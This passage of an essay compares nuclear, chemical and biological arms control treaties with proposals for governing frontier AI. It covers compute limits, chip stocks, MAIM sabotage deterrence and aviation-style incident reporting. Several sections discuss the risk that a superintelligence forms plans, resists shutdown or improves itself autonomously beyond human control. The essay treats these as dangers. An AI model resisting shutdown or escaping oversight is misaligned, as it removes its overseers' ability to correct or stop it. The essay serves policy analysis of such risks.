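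The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the government's correction was too small. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. That summer each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its site. The scientists buried a cable near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements for the largest tests, and both countries then ratified the treaty.

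The argument could have ended much sooner. Under the original treaty, the two sides would exchange data on their geology and past explosions only after ratifying it. American officials opposed ratification because they could not verify the limit well enough, partly for lack of these data.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allows five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate on disarmament.

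The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are keeping their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for a first bomb. It aims to do so within about one month for material that is nearly ready for a bomb and three months for spent reactor fuel, which needs more processing. As in the repeated game between two labs, cheating has to be detected sooner when it can be completed sooner.

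Other states could usually find a nuclear plant without help, but they couldn't tell from outside what happened in it, as an American official wrote in 1967. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, cite his memo to explain why the treaty needed inspectors. They also report that West German officials feared the Soviet Union would use the inspectors for industrial espionage in the nuclear industry. But the officials didn't mention any danger to the rest of their defences, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

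About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, though the treaty is only one reason. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The main weakness of the inspections was that checking declared material couldn't reveal an undeclared plant. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA developed an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, but states can choose whether to accept it.

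### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. A complete ban is easier to check than a cap because a single banned missile proves a violation, so inspectors don't need to know the total.

The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States first demanded inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators settled on a narrower arrangement, with continuous monitoring of only one missile factory. A sensor would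 show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Permanent inspections might not have detected the missile, because the inspectors had watched the gate of a ballistic missile factory and Russia could build cruise missiles elsewhere.

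### New START and what followed it

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to conceal their design. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved missiles.

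Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, a question that inspections could have helped settle.

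New START allowed one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the main limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister said after the treaty expired that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

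The American government wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador refused to join talks on cuts at this stage, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should reduce their arsenals first. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear danger, warns that without the treaty's data and regular meetings, each side is more likely to plan for the worst.

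On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't limit any weapon or give a date for talks. It does include China, which has never agreed to limit its strategic nuclear arms.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

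The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or storing biological weapons. States may still grow dangerous microbes for peaceful work such as making vaccines, so whether a laboratory is legal depends on its purpose and the amounts it keeps. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

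The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union instead expanded its programme soon after signing the convention. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

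In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether to believe them. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and revealed the scale of the weapons program. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. American intelligence agencies had long suspected a breach, but they couldn't prove it from outside, because a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Talks on adding inspections to the convention ended in 2001 without agreement.

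### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also covers materials with civilian uses, but it does have inspectors. It divides the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their danger and usefulness. A state may keep no more than one tonne of the substances on the strictest list, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. The mildest list includes phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must declare it, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200 tonnes. These thresholds let inspectors concentrate on a small part of an enormous industry.

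Chemical companies feared losing trade secrets and, according to Vaynman and Volpe, pressed for limits on the inspections. Under the managed-access rules, a plant can cover equipment or remove papers if it can show its compliance in another way. The American trade association behind Responsible Care, the self-regulation programme that let members assess themselves, helped work out these rules and campaigned for the treaty.

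By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that states had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. They had less success with weapons that states hid. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over a large stockpile, but international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, but none is known to have done so. A government may fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, or a retaliatory demand from its rival.

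### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control is rare, even though the world spends trillions of dollars a year on its armed forces. Coe and Vaynman think states often refuse inspections because an inspection that proves compliance may also show a rival where to attack. Fear of secret cheating is the obvious explanation for the rarity of arms control, but they think it is incomplete, because a state can calm that fear by letting inspectors in.

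In their model, state B can try to develop a weapon in secret, and state A can respond with a war or an arms race. For an illustration, suppose that the matters in dispute are worth 1 per period to the two states together, and that each period counts for 99% as much as the one before. The whole future is then worth 100. A war now would give A 70 and B 10 and destroy the other 20, but if B got the weapon, a war would give B 70. Working on the weapon costs B 1 per period and has a chance λ of succeeding. If it doesn't succeed in that period, A detects the work with probability τ. If A would go to war on discovering a breach, a deal without inspections can hold when

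0.99 × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × 20 ≥ 0.99 × λ × 60 − 1.

The 20 is what the states save by avoiding war, which is also the most A can offer B for keeping the deal. B loses that reward if A detects the work or if the weapon succeeds, because success would reveal the work to A. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. A needs at least a 17% chance per period of detecting the work if λ is 10%, and at least a 79% chance if λ is 30%.

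When spies and satellites can't achieve that, B has to admit inspectors, and what they learn may make a war more profitable for A. A must then get at least as much from the deal as from using that information in a war, and B must get at least as much as from expelling the inspectors and racing for the weapon. A deal is possible only if these two minimums add up to no more than 100. In the example, inspections can raise A's value from war from 70 to about 85 before a deal becomes impossible if λ is 10%, but only to about 73 if λ is 30%. A weapon that B can develop quickly therefore requires more inspection, even though the deal can survive less of a gain to A from what the inspectors learn.

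One surprising result is that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, no matter how strongly B was tempted. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off militarily than without the deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three sets of cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Most of the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the sites of his Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and protected him. He had good reason to worry about inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

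Between the world wars, limits on land and air forces needed inspections because an army could quickly make use of civilian workers, vehicles and aircraft. But British ministers feared that inspectors would reveal how depleted Britain's military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The same governments could limit battleships because they could see them without inspectors.

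Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better spy satellites. The INF negotiations are stronger evidence that monitoring affects whether states reach a deal, because the two sides agreed after redesigning the inspections to expose less.

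Some of the claims go further than the evidence. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq and the United States would have avoided the 2003 war without the trade-off, but the United States was trying to remove Saddam even while inspections continued, so proof of disarmament might not have satisfied it. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The theory also explains why states sign a deal better than it explains why they later leave. Japan could see foreign battleships as easily in 1934, when it renounced the Washington Naval Treaty, as in 1922, when it signed, and Russia stopped New START's inspections after years of allowing them.

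Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied could avoid the trade-off. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report a breach and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows how one side can spoil such an arrangement.

### When military and civilian technology look alike

Vaynman and Volpe ask how the technology itself affects this trade-off. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so calling a technology dual-use does little to explain why states can limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe therefore use two other measures.

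Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the objects look like, how they are made, where they are kept and how quickly they could be converted from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high.

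| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites: the best prospects for limits | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: narrow limits, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, later satellites: almost no agreements |

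Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases. Five cases were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination they call a "dead zone" and expect AI to share. The Biological Weapons Convention was the only agreement they found in that zone.

Space weapons became harder to limit as spacecraft gained more uses. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could generally tell what Soviet ones were for, so the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the two countries discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. American negotiators insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon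 but struggled to prove it. Two later rounds of talks also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

Long-range missiles became easier to limit. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and launched from well-known centres. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made SALT I possible, citing a 1971 American intelligence report that described the differences. Vaynman and Coe had earlier credited better satellites. Both explanations may be right, since satellite photographs help only if the two kinds of rocket look different.

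The theory fits its cases partly because of how Vaynman and Volpe classify them. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it was flawed by its lack of verification. But if a weak agreement and no agreement in the dead zone both confirm the theory, few outcomes could refute it. Vaynman and Volpe also classify chemical technology as having few uses because chemical weapons had a narrow military role, although civilian industry uses chemicals widely. If they gave civilian use more weight, the Chemical Weapons Convention would be a striking exception in the dead zone. Its drafters made the treaty workable by specifying particular substances and amounts, so the wording of a limit can partly make up for a technology being hard to control.

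### Conditions for success

Limits last longer when a country that cheats needs a long time to gain an advantage. This was true of the naval treaties, because a battleship took years to build. New START doesn't fit this pattern well, because the United States and Russia could add warheads to existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could win a race to add warheads, according to Liang. Yet the limits lasted 15 years, perhaps because each side knew that the other could respond in the same way.

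Treaties also hold better when they limit something outsiders can count, such as ships, missiles or silos. The Threshold Test Ban limited the explosive yield of nuclear tests. Each side could only estimate the other's yields, and the estimates were far enough off to cause false accusations. The Soviet Union probably kept to the limit anyway. Imprecise measurement harms trust more than compliance, and it may be good enough if neither side gains much from a small violation.

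States need a way to prove that they have complied without revealing much else. Negotiators managed this with a sensor at a missile factory and with covers on warheads under New START. Iraq gave up its banned weapons but never found a form of proof that both it and the United States could accept. Disarming in secret therefore did little to protect Saddam Hussein from the American invasion.

Each party must also get something from the treaty, though they need not all want the same thing. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. He shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated limits on missile defences in 1972. Treaties with unequal terms can last, although Japan's resentment of its naval ratio suggests that such terms are fragile. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is far more unequal, since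 it lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else, and it has lasted for more than half a century. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which helps explain why both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. Many of those states were also safer if their neighbours had no bomb, and some had a nuclear ally to protect them.

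A ban is easier to keep when its parties don't think they need the weapon. Chemical weapons are of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, which made them easier for the major powers to give up. Relying on this condition is risky, as the Biological Weapons Convention showed. American leaders thought the weapons had little value and assumed too readily that Soviet leaders agreed.

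Finally, somebody has to respond to a breach. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to respond because it wants to protect negotiations, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Five years passed between the American accusation over the INF Treaty and the withdrawal, which supports this view. The Reagan administration made the opposite error with its claims about Soviet tests, alleging a breach that probably never happened. The INF Treaty also fits the condition badly because the United States eventually responded by leaving, which freed both countries to build the missiles the treaty had banned.

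## Where the comparison with weapons holds and where it fails

Those treaties limited ships, missiles, warheads, chemicals and microbes. Whether their methods would work for AI depends on how closely AI resembles these things. Writers disagree about the resemblance partly because they compare AI to weapons for different purposes.

### Who compares AI with weapons, and why

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA", the agency that inspects nuclear material. The new authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict deployment. They also suggested that the leading projects could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability,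 an early version of pacing.

The authority OpenAI proposed would need more power than the IAEA has ever had, because it would have to inspect the leading AI labs, while the IAEA never controlled the American or Soviet arsenals. OpenAI also did not mention any reward like the peaceful nuclear technology that states get under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examined the period from 1944 to 1951, when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid a nuclear arms race. They found that governments facing such a danger may adopt plans that would normally look naive, but that support for these plans can be brief and cynical. They think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so removing any one would not have saved it. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single episode.

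*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (Maas, 2019) asks a narrower question about AI in armed forces. Maas argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. He also expected many military systems to remain prone to "normal accidents", which arise from the ordinary workings of a complex system, and concluded that promising to keep a human in control gives little assurance. The Hugging Face incident fits this description well, since OpenAI's staff were in charge throughout and received several alarms.

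Later writers studied existing agreements for guidance on drafting. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls by their purpose, the powers they created, who governed them and who broke them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, with commentary connecting it to existing agreements.

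*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model because the dangers are similar in scale and AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. It sets chemical weapons treaties aside for brevity. This is a significant omission because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private manufacturers and materials with civilian uses, as an AI agreement would have to.

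*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics usually object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply useful concepts, show what won't work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is reasonable, but she included only works that engaged with the nuclear case and made recommendations from it, so her sample leaves out many people who think the comparison is useless.

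### Nine points of comparison

| Question | Weapons under treaties | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count it? | Usually, for ships, missiles and silos | Chips and data centres, in part; models, no | For hardware only |
| Can a thief copy it? | The design, but not the material | The whole model | No |
| Do civil and dangerous uses differ? | Clearly for missiles, poorly for chemicals and microbes | Hardly at all | Only with the hardest cases |
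| Who makes it? | Mostly states and their contractors | Companies | Better for chemicals than for nuclear weapons |
| How fast does it change? | Over years or decades | Over months | No |
| Do the parties agree on the danger? | Largely, for nuclear weapons after Hiroshima | No | Not yet |
| Could the holder lose control of it? | Rarely | Possibly | No, which favours an agreement |
| Is there a stable balance? | Yes, between large nuclear powers | Unknown | Doubtful |
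| Can the parties reverse a breach? | Often, by destroying the weapon | Only before the model spreads | In part |

Some researchers compare advanced chips to enriched uranium because both are physical and hard to make. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who developed the comparison, acknowledge its limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

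Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. A thief who copies an AI model needs chips to run it but can skip the training. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills two terabytes and could be copied in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Toby Ord, in a study that Hatz reviews, concludes from the Soviet spying that key ideas would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for last-minute safety work.

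Civil and dangerous uses overlap more in AI than in the technologies most weapons treaties cover. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that a model that helps design drugs may also help someone create a new pathogen. Limits on development may be easier to define than limits on use. Ordinary customers don't need thousands of agents designing the next frontier model without human direction, so an agreement could treat that activity as dangerous without restricting medicine or office work. But inspectors would need access to a lab to tell automated AI research from other computing.

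Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that companies, by contrast, are likely to keep advancing AI whatever governments do. An AI treaty would therefore depend on each government's ability to control its own firms. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can arrange inspections of private plants. Private ownership has an advantage too, since labs can adopt common rules without waiting for a parliament to ratify them.

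In November 2025 OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling about fortyfold a year. At that rate, work that cost $1 million would cost $25,000 a year later. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* suggests that traditional treaties may be too slow for such a technology. This is a good argument against writing technical limits into a treaty that takes years to amend, but states could still agree on a procedure for setting the limits and let a technical body update them.

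Everyone at the atomic talks of 1946 knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe think the risk of AI accidents is harder to grasp because it can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. But shared knowledge of the danger was not enough to produce an agreement in 1946. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues see no comparable understanding on AI.

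Nuclear weapons also have a natural stopping point, because once a state can absorb an attack and still destroy its attacker, more warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious such plateau in the strategic value of AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The INF Treaty is consistent with this, because it banned only ground-launched missiles and left both sides with missiles on submarines and aircraft. The finding counts heavily against a permanent ban on superintelligence, but less against pacing, under which states would wait while keeping the AI they already have.

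A lab can undo some breaches by deleting a model that exceeded the limit, but it can't recall weights that anyone has downloaded or make its researchers forget how they trained the model. Knowledge of how to build missiles also survived disarmament, but a state that wanted them back had to build new ones.

### Why losing control changes the calculation

An extra missile mainly endangers the enemies of the state that builds it, although missiles can also cause accidents. A superintelligence, unlike a missile, might form plans and resist being switched off, so the state that builds it could lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else. This risk gives the state a selfish reason for restraint.

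The payoffs from the earlier race between two labs can show the difference, with states in place of labs. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose now that a state racing alone has a probability p of losing control, which would cost both states 20. Its expected payoff is

5 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 5 − 25p.

The expected payoff from racing alone is less than 3 once p exceeds 8%. A state that put the risk at 20% would expect 0 from racing alone, so it would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. With ordinary missiles, p is close to zero, so the temptation to race alone remains.

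This advantage disappears if even one side thinks the risk is low. A government that puts the risk at 1% expects 4.75 from racing alone, so it races. Its worried rival then faces a 20% risk of disaster even if it holds back. By the rival's estimate, joining the race is better unless that would raise the total risk above about 24%. The rival could also try to stop the other state by force.

A general fear of AI isn't enough either. A government might think that a rival's engineers have a 20% chance of losing control but that its own have only a 2% chance. It would expect 4.5 from racing alone, and fear of its rival would give it another reason to hurry. Labs can reason the same way, each believing it would be the safest winner. Restraint becomes easier only when each party doubts its own ability to control the system. Independent tests of a lab's own models are therefore more useful for reaching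 an agreement than general warnings about AI.

A shared danger can also give rivals a reason to help each other with safety. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that complex safety technology was harder to share because the two sides had to work closely together and risk revealing sensitive information. Sharing monitoring tools for AI agents would probably raise the same problem, since a lab can hardly explain in detail how it monitors a model without revealing something about how the model works.

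### A yield limit and a compute limit

A limit on training compute resembles the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests. It restricts compute as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, which are harder to measure, much as the test limit restricts explosive yield as a proxy for new warheads.

Under favourable conditions, outsiders could estimate the two quantities with similar accuracy. Suppose analysts know that a data centre used 20,000 chips for one 90-day training run, and that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. If the chips worked at 40% of capacity, the run used about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. At 65%, it used about 1.01 × 10^26, just over a limit of 10^26. The higher estimate is about 1.6 times the lower one, while the error in the seismic example was a factor of 1.85.

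The comparison fails over time because a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the parties would have to lower the limit 64-fold over four years, from 10^26 to about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, to hold capability steady. Each cut would also bring smaller companies and universities under a rule meant for frontier labs.

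AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 needed much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models, partly because of better algorithms, and it surprised senior American officials and many leading developers. Anyone who judged DeepSeek only by its stock of chips would have underestimated it.

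A small breach of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests also had limited consequences, since both superpowers already had larger warheads. Nobody can be sure that the first training run above a compute limit will be as harmless. A compute limit could still work if runs above it required fuller safety tests and the parties agreed in advance how often to lower it. It would be much less reliable as the only barrier to superintelligence.

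### Naval tonnage and model size

Limiting AI models by their number of parameters would be less reliable than the 1922 limits on battleship tonnage. Tonnage was a fair guide to a battleship's power, because guns, armour and engines are heavy, but a model with more parameters is not always stronger. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on most tests, yet a limit of 100 billion parameters would have banned only Gopher.

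The naval treaty also limited the size of whole fleets, but a cap on model size would not limit how many copies a lab ran. OpenAI could have run ten times as many agents in its July tests without using a larger model.

A country's total stock of advanced chips is a closer counterpart to fleet tonnage. It takes time to build up, outsiders can count it at least partly, and it limits training and the number of copies that can run at once. Limiting it would also revive the old quarrel over shares. Japan came to resent its lower naval ratio, and a government with fewer chips would have similar reasons to reject a limit that fixed its position. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues draw the same lesson from the Baruch Plan, warning that rivals won't accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

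### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction also restrained the superpowers, because each expected that if it launched a nuclear attack, the other would destroy it in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed an equivalent for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

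Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival seeking dominance through superintelligence would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If every state expected this response, none would start such a project. The clearest trigger would be fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which a large fleet of AI systems develops its successors without human help.

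*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of this kind may arise without any agreement. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. These precedents are imperfect because the targets were much less able to retaliate than China or the United States would be, and because North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

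In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that AI meets them. For example, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Victims can identify who launched a missile more easily than who launched a cyberattack. Sabotage may also fail, since developers can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Finally, the threat of sabotage may not be credible. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might consider an attack on an American AI project too dangerous.

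Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that several of these objections judge MAIM by the wrong standard. MAIM depends on stopping a project beforehand, so a state doesn't need to survive an attack and retaliate. A developer that expects sabotage has reason to be cautious even if it would never learn who was responsible. They also think states can deter each other without exact red lines. Their example is the American power grid, which no rival has taken down even though the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that vague threats work.

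Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5 and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage causes no further loss, it must succeed more than 95% of the time to make the attempt unprofitable. If each successful act of sabotage also causes 50 of other damage, for example through a wider conflict, a success rate of about 63% is enough. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from the fear of escalation, which is also the main danger of the arrangement.

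Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful against a determined state, because the state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. They add that a race to superintelligence would invite attacks whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They want states to discuss red lines, agree on steps of escalation and accept inspections, so that a misunderstanding is less likely to lead to an attack. This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful race, but it is less persuasive when MAIM is compared with a verified agreement, which could remove much of the reason to attack.

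Timing is the weakest part of the scheme. AI Frontiers notes that progress could come in rapid bursts across many sites while a rival is still working out what it has seen. A government that noticed a stockpile of chips might mistake a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence and attack, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the path from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take days or weeks.

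MAIM also conflicts with the strong security that most proposed lab standards include. Labs need it to stop criminals and foreign agents from stealing model weights, but MAIM requires rival states to be able to see and disrupt frontier projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone. Labs that followed strict security standards could therefore make MAIM less stable, unless governments had another way to check what the labs were doing.

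Some of the same critics draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival's lead would not be decisive. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Both proposals would reduce the pressure to attack first, but resilience against a rival's superintelligence is hard to plan because nobody knows what such a system could do. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can build something more verifiable.

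### Building codes, aviation and the ozone layer

Arms control limits how many weapons a state has, or what kind, but most treaties don't make the remaining weapons any safer. Building codes address the builder's own mistakes. Cities revise their codes after fires, and an owner may have to show that a building meets the code before anyone moves in. A lab should do something similar before it trains or uses a more capable model. But building inspectors draw on experience with thousands of similar structures, and there would be no such experience with a first superintelligence. The damage from its failure also wouldn't stay local, unlike the damage from a building's collapse.

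Aviation offers the best model for learning from accidents. Investigators publish the causes of a crash so that every airline can avoid a repeat, and American pilots can report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them, and receive some protection from penalties. Hatz describes work by Ortega that draws on aviation and nuclear power and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. This comparison is the most immediately useful one because OpenAI failed to act on its early warnings in 2026.

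Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the attempts to put aviation under international control between 1920 and 1945 may be the closest historical parallel after the atomic bomb. Those attempts failed, but the technical safety rules that grew out of the 1944 Chicago Convention now apply almost everywhere. Shared AI test methods might likewise succeed even if governments never agree on a limit on AI capability. However, aircraft safety rules have rarely required a country to give up a military lead, and they improved over many flights and crashes.

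The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better model for a limit that has to change. Governments agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty, and by 1990 they had replaced the halving with a complete phase-out. An AI agreement could lower its compute threshold in the same way. As in AI, private companies made the product and the harm crossed borders.

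The Montreal Protocol was helped by the fact that companies could develop other chemicals to cool refrigerators, and some of the largest producers were well placed to sell them. A state that wants superintelligence for military dominance has no safer substitute. A lab that mainly wants to cure diseases or sell software may have one, if less capable or more specialised systems can do most of what it needs.

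### The case that AI is a normal technology

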